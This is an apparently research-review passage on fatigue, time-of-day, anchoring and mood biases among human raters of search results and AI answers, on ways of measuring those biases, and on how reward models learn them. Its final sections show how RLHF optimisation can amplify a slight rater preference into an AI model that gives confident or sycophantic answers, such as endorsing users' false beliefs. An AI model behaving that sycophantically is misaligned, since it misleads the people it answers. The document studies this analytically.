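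The main dataset contained several hundred thousand scores from several hundred judges, in almost 20 combinations of language and region. The software gave each judge a random mix of the pages and queries available at the time. Without random assignment, a judge might get worse pages at night and give lower scores then, even if her standards had not changed.

Judges differed enormously in leniency. After the researchers adjusted for how much each had worked, individual levels still ranged from 7 to 79 points. If strict people tended to work at night, average scores would fall at night even if nobody became stricter. The researchers used a mixed-effects model to deal with this:

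score = overall average + judge's usual leniency + effect of the hour + leftover variation

The model estimates a separate leniency for every judge, so its estimate of the hour's effect depends mainly on how the same judges' scores change from one hour to another. Hourly differences remained in this model, which means they did not come only from different judges working at different hours. The researchers used similar models for the other influences.

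| Influence | Change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 |
| Each hour into a working session | +1.09 |
| Each score already given in the session | +0.013 |
| Each earlier page from the same website | +0.5 |

### Scores by hour and by day

Judges gave much lower scores between 2am and 6am, and higher ones in the morning and early afternoon. The highest- and lowest-scoring hours were 6.5 points apart. Bing often compares versions of its search engine that differ by only a few points. If judges scored one version's pages before dawn and another's at lunchtime, the second could score higher without being any better. Thomas and colleagues warn that this can happen by accident, because a new version may return pages that nobody has labelled, and judges then score them later than the rest.

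Judges may have given lower scores at night because they were tired or sleepy. Mood may also have played a part. The researchers cite studies in which people smiled more and posted more cheerfully on Twitter during the day, but the cheerfulness on Twitter lasted later into the evening than the high scores did. The pages judged at night may also have differed from those judged by day, because the software could mix only the pages waiting at the time.

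The drop at night was smaller at weekends. A person's body clock runs much the same way at weekends as on weekdays, so it can't fully explain the drop. Judges may have slept better at weekends, or they may have had different work to do.

Scores were generally higher early in the week, but the pattern varied by country. American judges were much more generous at weekends, Chinese judges less so, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays. These differences suggest that local routines, as well as biology, affect scores.

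As with politeness, a general change in raters' generosity affects thumbs ratings more than preference comparisons. A developer who compares one model's daytime thumbs ratings with another's nighttime ratings may mistake the effect of the hour for a difference in quality.

### Why faster and more similar scores suggest less effort

Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a run of scores without a break of more than an hour. As a session went on, scores rose, each score became more like the one before it, and judges spent about 0.16 seconds less on each successive label. The researchers think mental fatigue is the most likely cause. Judges had to check several qualities besides topic, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate.

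A few unchecked pages would be enough to produce the rise. If pages deserve 50 points on average and a tired judge gives about 4% of them 75 without checking, her average rises by one point.

Faster work alone is weak evidence of fatigue. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people who labelled tweets sped up over roughly the first 25, probably because they were learning the task. The rise in the Bing judges' scores makes fatigue a more likely explanation in their case, since learning gives a judge no obvious reason to become more generous.

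Other explanations are possible. Thomas and colleagues note that their screen may have made the buttons for high scores easier to click. A judge might also use a narrower range of scores once she has seen enough pages to know what is typical, even if she is trying as hard as before.

Time of day could also explain part of the rise. A session that starts at 8am moves towards the hours when scores are highest, and one that starts at 10pm moves towards the hours when scores are lowest. Scores tended to rise during daytime sessions and fall during overnight ones. If tired judges simply approved whatever they saw, their scores should have risen at night as well. The researchers suggest that fatigue may combine with other time-of-day effects.

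The analysis of sessions tracked judges' scores and speed, but not their accuracy. Researchers could give some judges a break at a random point and see whether they slowed down and became stricter again. That would test whether rest reverses the change, which it must do for the change to count as fatigue.

### First scores, familiar websites and other influences

The first score of a session influenced later ones. In a set of more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges, judges who started a session with "bad" used that label about 9% more often afterwards and used "perfect" 14% less often. Those who started with "perfect" used it 47% more often afterwards. Only the rarely used label "fair" did not follow this pattern.

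The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the first label's influence had disappeared soon after the tenth. This pattern fits anchoring better than differences between judges, though such differences could explain some of it. A generous judge would give high scores throughout a session, so her later labels would match her first about equally often all the way through.

The direction of anchoring varies. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which judges who had just read 20 good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than judges who had just read 20 poor ones. The judges all worked on a single topic, which may have made differences in quality easier to notice.

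Judges also gave higher scores to websites they had seen more often. The fifth page a judge saw from a site scored about two points higher than the first. Psychologists call a growing preference for familiar things the mere-exposure effect. Time in the session can't explain the increase, because it was almost unrelated to the number of times a judge had seen a site. But popular sites may appear more often because they are better, and would then supply most of the fifth and sixth pages. The researchers don't report adjusting for each site's quality.

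In one test, 1,000 inexperienced judges compared two whole pages of search results side by side. The results were the same, but one page had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In a larger test, experienced judges made over 50,000 comparisons of about 5,000 pairs, and being on the left increased preference by only about 2%. The judges' experience could explain the gap, but the researchers didn't test both groups on the same pages.

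Switching between tasks was associated with slightly lower accuracy in an analysis of more than 300 million small tasks, including transcription, image labelling and search, done by over 100,000 people. People worked on an average of 2.14 kinds of task a day, and agreement with gold items was about 0.3% lower for each additional kind. Switching may have distracted people, but those who were doing badly may also have moved to other work before the platform blocked them.

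### A sudden drop during a religious festival

In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The judging software and the workload had not changed, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no change to the search engine large enough to explain the drop. The score returned to normal when judges labelled a further set of pages.

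The unusual labels came mainly from a few countries, and in most of them many people were celebrating a major religious festival that began as the scores fell. The researchers suspect that fasting, ceremonies and disrupted routines left some judges tired or hungry, but they can't confirm this because they did not interview the judges. Whatever the cause, the error was systematic, so collecting more labels during those days would not have corrected it.

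### Do people who rate AI outputs get tired?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such changes among RLHF raters. Studies of similar work are small and give mixed results.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording preferences between AI answers. It reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when people simply chose the better answer, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with the paper's own method. Only five people used each method, so one unusually tired or careful person could account for much of the difference.

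*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) checked for fatigue by recording how long raters spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. Raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast rater, partly because their pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but someone who was careless from the start could also keep a steady pace.

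Judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) read two texts and chose the one that seemed more human. They picked the text from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last. The judges may not have tired, but fatigue could also have gone undetected, because their choices were close to an even split from the start and had little room to become more random.

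A pattern that looks like fatigue can have another cause. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people's scores for chatbot answers rose and became more alike after the first turn of a conversation, much as the Bing scores did over a session. But people compared answers from several models in the first turn and then continued with the model they had rated highest, so they would naturally give its later answers higher and more similar scores even if they weren't tired.

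Longer projects pose another problem because raters' lives change while they work. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

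Two of the students also began giving longer runs of the same label, which could be a sign of fatigue. But speed and agreement changed at different times. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when they still agreed well, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. The fifth batch also coincided with university tests and deadlines.

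Agreement depended much more on how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, 0.80 when they took between a minute and an hour, and 0.65 when they took more than a day. Tiredness is unlikely to cause such a large drop within an hour. All three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, and they may have been sitting together and discussing the tweets at those times, although the software hid each student's labels from the others.

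Simulations can't show how large the effect of fatigue is. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested software that chooses people to label data partly by their mood and tiredness. The software reduced errors, but the people were simulated, and she set the effect of fatigue herself, at 2% in some runs and 4% in others.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence that tired people make worse decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Two food breaks split the judges' day into three sessions. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session, but almost never by the end. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where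 he is.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. Parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners lost more often, so favorable rulings could decline before a break even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

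In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that sensible planning could also produce much of the decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave more of the favourable ones until afterwards. Sessions of quick refusals also fit in more cases, so refusals will be especially common among the cases very late in a session.

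A larger study found that hunger may make judges more lenient. Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen (2023) examined about half a million criminal cases in India and Pakistan, in courts that assigned cases to judges at random. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the Ramadan fast was longer, and higher courts overturned fewer of their decisions. Ramadan changes more than a judge's meals, so hunger may not be the only cause. Still, based on this study, developers have little reason to expect hungry raters to be harsh, or to assume that the collapse in favorable parole rulings would also occur among people rating chatbot answers.

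### The failed replications of ego depletion

The parole study drew on a theory called ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry people sat near fresh chocolate biscuits but could eat only radishes. They then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while people who could eat the biscuits kept trying for about 19.

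A 2010 review of 198 tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person who had just used self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 67% of the time. But the average may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

Large experiments with methods fixed in advance found much smaller effects. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the computer task in that study was a poor test of the theory. Vohs then led a project in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with other tasks, and the effect was 0.06. Another project, with 12 laboratories, found a significant effect, but it was only 0.10. With an effect of that size, a person who had used self-control would do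 worse than one who hadn't about 53% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weakens a person's later performance. They are much weaker evidence about hours of rating, because the tasks meant to deplete people were short. Mackworth's watchers missed more signals after half an hour, whatever the explanation, and a rater can do worse in her sixth hour without having used up a store of willpower.

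### Sleep loss and mood

Sleep loss clearly harms attention. In an experiment that Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003, people slept six hours a night or less for two weeks. By the end, they did as badly on attention and memory tests as people kept awake for one or two whole nights. Their own ratings of sleepiness rose much less, so asking raters whether they are tired may not identify those who are short of sleep.

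Some evidence comes from everyday computer use, which is closer to rating work. A 2017 study by Tim Althoff and colleagues, cited by Thomas and colleagues, compared sleep records from wearable devices with how fast more than 30,000 people typed and clicked while using a search engine. Two consecutive nights of less than six hours' sleep were associated with slower performance for six days. However, the study measured speed, and a slower rater may still choose the right answer.

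The effect of sleep loss on what people decide is less certain. In 2017 Kyoungmin Cho and colleagues reported that American judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when many people have slept less. Holger Spamann argued the following year that this result did not hold under a more appropriate analysis.

The evidence on mood is also mixed. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people questioned by telephone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, which suggested that people had mistaken a passing mood for a judgement about their lives. But in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from over a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction.

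Some studies have found that mood affects professional work. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan reported in 2018 that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Thomas and colleagues cite studies linking online workers' moods to the quality of their labels. If happier people label more accurately, their mood may be the cause, or they may be happier because the work is going well.

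These mood studies do not test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strain makes raters favour comforting answers. To test it directly, researchers could give rested and strained raters the same pairs of answers, one comforting and one practical, and compare how often each group chooses the comforting one.

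## How the influences are measured

An experiment can isolate the effect of strain by giving rested and strained raters the same pairs of answers, because little else differs between the groups. In ordinary rating work, the answers, the raters and the hours all vary at once. Developers can still measure some influences if they shuffle the order of answers, repeat some items, and record who judged each item and when.

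### Changing one feature at random

A randomised experiment can show how much a feature changes ratings on average. A researcher might write a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, then randomly assign each rater to see one of them. Each version should then get a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, so a large difference in ratings is probably due to the wording.

An experiment that compares ratings of different versions of an answer works only if the versions differ in nothing but the feature being tested. An AI told to make an answer sound more confident may also delete a useful caveat, and raters may react to the missing caveat. The experiment also can't show whether raters are wrong to respond to the feature, since liking a kind tone, for instance, can be a real preference.

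Small effects take many ratings to detect. Suppose confident wording raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,560 comparisons in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, and more if each rater made several of them. An experiment with a few dozen comparisons will usually miss an effect of that size.

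Swapping the positions of two answers can reveal position bias because their content stays the same. Suppose A wins 70% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The natural logarithms of the odds are 0.85 and 0. With β at 1, half their sum (0.42) is A's lead in quality, and half their difference (also 0.42) is the advantage of being on the left. A developer can calculate these values only if it recorded which side each answer was on. An even split between left and right across all raters doesn't rule out position bias, because some raters may favour the left and others the right.

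### How often raters contradict themselves

Having a rater judge the same item twice shows how much random noise is in her choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, they judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Some of the other 32% may have been ties rather than reversals, because people could also say that the answers were about the same. If all of them were reversals, and everyone had the same chance of picking their favoured answer each time, that chance would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

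People were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%). The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible precaution, but the difference could be due to chance because the sample was small (46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones).

Raters' consistency also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rescored some pairs after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, since two scores picked at random would be that close 52% of the time. Still, judging how similar two answers are is probably easier than deciding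 which one is better.

Repeating a question tests the stability of a rater's preferences more directly than secretly swapping their choice, but a consistent rater can still be biased. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it both times. Switching the answers' sides when the question is repeated would reveal a habit of clicking on the left, but not a preference for length.

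### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Agreement among raters can come from shared bias as well as accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that differences among the people are unlikely to explain large disagreements between them and AI judges. That conclusion is fair, but showing whether the nine people were right would require comparing their scores with independently checked answers.

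The level of agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared pairs of research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, or 90% if a tie counts as agreeing with any verdict. Choosing "A", "B" or "tie" at random with equal chances would give 33% and 78%, so the 90% figure shows less agreement than it seems to.

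Shared bias can also make a reward model look better than it is. Developers often test a reward model by checking whether it predicts human choices that were not in its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal the bias if those choices come from the same biased raters, because a model that has learned the bias will predict their choices well.

### Gold items, sensitivity and criterion

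Gold items measure accuracy directly, but only on questions with a known answer. Some are so easy that they test little more than attention. For example, the items scored for similarity included pairs of identical answers. Raters gave these pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements and never scored them below 4. The raters were clearly paying attention, but identical pairs don't test whether they could spot a subtle difference.

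A developer who plants both good and bad outputs can also find out why a reviewer's results have changed. Signal detection theory separates the reviewer's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell bad outputs from good ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before flagging one. The theory assumes that each output gives her an impression of how bad it is. These impressions form one bell curve for good outputs and another for bad ones, and she flags any output whose impression exceeds her criterion.

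Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both use the width of the curves (one standard deviation) as their unit:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that they flag. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A criterion of 0 means that the person leans neither towards flagging nor against it, and a positive criterion means that they are reluctant to flag.

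Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Some months later, she catches 60% and wrongly flags 3%.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.28 | −1.88 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

She now needs stronger evidence to flag an output, but she can still tell good outputs from bad ones as well as before, so more training in recognising errors would probably not help much. If her false alarm rate had stayed at 10% while her hit rate fell to 60%, her sensitivity would have dropped to 1.5. The fall in her hit rate alone can't show whether she has become less sensitive or only needs stronger evidence.

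The change can raise or lower her overall accuracy, depending on how many of the test items are bad. If 5% are bad, her accuracy rises from 89.5% to 95%. If half are bad, it falls from 85% to 78.5%.

These estimates need a large test. With 100 good and 100 bad items on each occasion, the change in her criterion would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.35, so the developer could be confident that it had risen. But the margin for the change in sensitivity would be about 0.7, so the test could miss a moderate loss of ability. Planting that many bad outputs could also change how she reviews, because people flag more readily when targets are common. She might be more alert during the test than in her ordinary work.

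### Separating the rater, the item and the time

Statistical models can estimate several influences at once from ordinary ratings. The model in the Bing study separated each judge's leniency from the effect of the hour, and researchers can add a term for the quality of each item.

Such a model can separate the effects of the rater, the item and the hour only if several raters score the same items and each rater works at different hours. If only one person rates the medical answers, and she works only at night, her low scores could come from her strictness, the quality of the answers or the hour. Assigning items to raters and times at random prevents this.

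In preference comparisons, where general leniency cancels out, the hour matters only if it changes how a rater responds to some difference between the answers, such as length:

log odds of preferring A = quality of A − quality of B + (g + h × hours worked) × (length of A − length of B)

Here g is the rater's preference for length at the start of a shift, and h is how much that preference grows each hour. Suppose g is 0.2, h is 0.05, and A is one unit longer than B but no better. The rater then chooses A 55% of the time at the start of her shift and 62% after six hours.

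If raters judged the same pairs at different points in their shifts, a developer could estimate h without knowing which answers were correct. But a positive h would not prove that fatigue was the cause, since boredom could have the same effect.

### Recording how raters read

A rater's final choice doesn't show whether she read both answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues studied how people reach a choice by blurring the text except where the rater placed her mouse pointer. They recruited 300 online workers to judge ten pairs each, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset.

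Workers reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the chosen answer 38% of the time and the rejected answer 25% of the time. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially the rejected one, so many of them had probably decided before they finished reading.

Workers who agreed with each other reread more often. Those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. One plausible explanation is that people reread to confirm a choice but go back and forth when they can't decide.

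Workers who agreed had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But two people who stop halfway through an answer may agree because neither reached a false claim in the last paragraph. The study had no independently checked answers, so it can't show whether careful readers were right more often. Revealing text with a mouse also slows people down, and they may read differently on an ordinary screen.

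### Runs of identical labels

A rater who has stopped thinking about each item may give the same label many times in a row. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured such runs among the three students who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the students also produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch on. The researchers describe this as consistent with "autopilot" labelling.

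Runs also occur by chance. About 43% of the tweets in the final dataset were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If those labels came in random order, the average run would be:

1 / (1 − (0.43² + 0.42² + 0.15²)) = 1.6

The students' runs were therefore slightly shorter than this benchmark early on and slightly longer later. A change in the mix of tweets could produce a similar increase. If a batch were 55% neutral, 37% negative and 8% positive, the average run would be 1.8 even if a student labelled every tweet carefully.

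To test for this, researchers could shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones. The third student's runs grew less consistently than the others', although all three labelled the same tweets. This suggests that the tweets alone do not explain how the runs grew, but three people are too few to show how common autopilot labelling is.

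Speed was no better an indicator of disagreement, since the students spent almost the same time on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

### Eye tracking, pupil size, heart rate and EEG

Sensors can record changes that a rater may not notice or report. Eye trackers record where she looks and for how long. They can also measure the size of her pupils, which widen with mental effort but respond to light and emotion too. Her heart rate can rise with stress, but also with movement or coffee. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can detect a response within a fraction of a second after she reads a word.

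Eye tracking can help predict what a rater will choose and how sure they feel. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports on eye-tracking recordings of 30 people making 1,800 comparisons between AI-generated images. People's gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose about a second before they decided. A statistical model predicted the choice 68% of the time, even when the data left out the last place each person looked.

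People who reported low confidence switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those who reported high confidence. The researchers adjusted for each person's usual rate of switching, so the difference was not only due to some people being both restless and unsure. The number of switches correctly predicted whether a person was highly confident in 66% of cases, compared with 55% for always guessing that they weren't. The choices were matters of taste with no correct answer, so the study can't show that hesitant choices were worse.

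The results for text are harder to interpret. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they read and compared AI answers. They spent longer on each word of the rejected answers than of the preferred ones, but those labels came from the original dataset and matched the participants' own choices only 58% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show how people look at text they themselves prefer.

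Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and, like heart rate, can reflect stress or excitement. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for the preferred answers and 3.05 for the rejected ones, practically no difference. The researchers also recorded pupil size but left it out of their main comparison of preferred and rejected answers. Average pupil size ranged from about 12 to 18 pixels across groups of three people, which suggests that a developer would have to compare each rater's pupil size with that rater's usual level.

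A more basic limitation of EEG is that it may not reveal the errors raters miss. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used EEG to compare people's brain responses to accurate words and to false content from AI models that handle both images and text. The responses differed only when people correctly recognised the falsehood, so EEG might help detect that a rater has noticed an error.

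These tools may become easier to use outside a laboratory. The software in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) records users' gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second while they talk to chatbots and rate the answers. These records could reveal a lot about the users, so any gain in data quality would have to justify the loss of privacy.

Even a reliable measure of a rater's effort would not reliably show whether she had misjudged an answer. She may work hard because the question is difficult, or because she is careful or struggling to concentrate. She may also accept a false answer without effort because it sounds right.

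Suppose 20 out of 100 ratings are wrong, and a sensor detects high effort in 40% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. The sensor will flag eight wrong ratings and 20 right ones. If the developer discards all 28, the error rate falls only from 20% to 17%, and many careful judgements of difficult questions are lost. The developer would do better to ask another rater to check the flagged items.

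### A proposed audit for rater state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the effects of strain without measuring it directly. In preference data, an analyst could use timestamps to estimate how long raters had been working, and the share of recent prompts about abuse or self-harm to estimate how much distressing material they had seen. If strain affects ratings, preferences should drift as exposure increases. If the data identify each rater, the analyst can check whether the drift occurs within one person's work.

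The analyst would also have to account for changes in the prompts, the instructions and the AI model that wrote the answers. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after these adjustments and stronger if they still drifted with exposure, though other working conditions could have changed at the same time.

Since outsiders rarely have such records, the detailed protocol examines AI models instead of raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and borderline safety cases such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early a reply offers comfort and how much comfort it gives before turning to practical help. One measure is:

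(sentences that validate the user's feelings + 1) / (sentences that redirect the user + 1)

A reply with five validating sentences and one that suggests calling a friend scores 3, while a reply with two of each scores 1. If strained raters had rewarded immediate and unconditional comfort, the trained model's replies should score high on prompts about distress and close to 1 on neutral ones. This pattern could also arise because a company deliberately chose that style, or because distressed people need more comfort.

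The proposal, dated 30 September 2026, has no results from real data. It includes a plan for a pilot study of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot would test whether their measurements are reliable and can distinguish between models, not whether strain caused any difference. GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons used to train one of those versions, so the pilot could at most detect a style passed on from GPT-4o.

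## What biased ratings do to a trained model

An audit of a finished model can find traces of raters' errors only if training passes those errors on. The argument that training does this, and makes the errors worse, has four premises:

1. Human ratings contain systematic error.
2. A reward model trained on the ratings learns the error.
3. Training a language model to score highly on the reward model increases the error.
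4. Developers' ordinary checks do not reveal it.

Experimenters have deliberately varied confident wording and length, so there is good evidence that both cause systematic error in ratings. The evidence about tiredness is much weaker. Companies publish too little about their preference data for outsiders to say how much of it each of these influences affects.

### A bias term in the Bradley-Terry formula

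The standard formula assumes that only quality affects a rater's choice. To represent a systematic error, add a term b to each answer for whatever else attracts raters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × ((r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B)))))

Suppose β is 1, answer A has a quality of 1.0 and answer B has a quality of 0.8. B sounds confident, which is worth 0.5 points to raters, and A's plain wording adds nothing. Without the bias, raters would choose A 55% of the time. With it, B's total is 1.3, and raters choose B:

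1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 57%

The reward model sees only the choices, so it learns that B leads by 0.3 points. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards the truth, which is that B trails by 0.2. If raters choose B at exactly the expected rate, the estimates look like this:

| Comparisons | B's estimated lead (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
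| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

With 100 comparisons, the developer can't be sure which answer raters favour. With 1,000, she can be sure they favour B, the worse answer, and she will train her model towards it.

A bias of 0.5 points changes which answer raters prefer only when the two are close in quality. If A were better by 0.8 points, raters would still choose it more often, though its lead would look smaller than it is. If A sounded just as confident as B, the two bias terms would cancel. Bias therefore does the most damage when answers of similar quality differ in how they sound.

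The error can also spread beyond the pairs that raters judged. To score answers to new prompts, a reward model relies on features that recur across subjects, such as confident wording. If raters favoured confident answers when comparing medical advice, the model may give extra points to confident answers about tax law as well.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing 0% to 50% of the labels in hh-rlhf, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting datasets. One was built on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. Both then scored 8,552 test pairs whose labels Wu had not changed.

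Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average lead that the reward model gave to the answer people had chosen. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The two measures diverge because random reversals shrink a lead without changing who is ahead. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, and then 16% of the labels flip at random. The recorded share becomes:

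0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77%

With β at 1, the better answer's lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.2, but it still wins, and accuracy counts only wins.

A halved signal is therefore less serious than it sounds. If every lead shrank in the same proportion, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The order of the answers matters more, and it changed somewhat. With 10% of labels reversed, the DeBERTa reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

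Wu also tested whether reversing labels made the reward model choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. When the reward model was trained on the original labels, this raised the average score by 0.335. When half of the labels were reversed, its picks were no better than random ones, even though its own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu measured improvement with the reward model trained on the original labels. That model has whatever biases the original raters had, so the test can't show whether people would have found the answers better.

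Errors on close pairs did far more harm than errors on clear ones. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with either the smallest or the largest gap in score. Reversing the closest pairs left almost no signal in either reward model. It changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs. This is worrying because a bias towards confident wording also reverses close pairs first.

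Wu's explanation, that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, seems incomplete. In training, each label's effect on the scores is weighted by one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. That weight is about 0.5 for a near-tie, but 0.95 for a reversed label on a clear pair if the model gave the recorded choice a probability of 5%. The finding needs replication before developers rely on it.

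None of these reversals imitates a real bias, because Wu did not choose pairs by how confident or flattering the answers were. But one result suggests that such a bias could grow stronger when labels carry less information about quality. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

### How optimisation increases a bias

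Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the language model. In the ideal end state of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / λ), where score is the reward model's score for the answer and a smaller λ means a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model writes answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores B 0.3 points higher, the trained model will write B exp(0.3 / λ) times as often as A.

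| λ | Share of B after training | Share of B if scores matched quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 12% |

With λ at 0.1, the model gives the worse answer 95% of the time, although raters chose it only 57% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Take any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Training changes the share of answers that have it by:

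p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the original model's answers that have the behaviour. The average of exp(score / λ) is m₁ among those answers, m₀ among the others and Z among all answers. The behaviour becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

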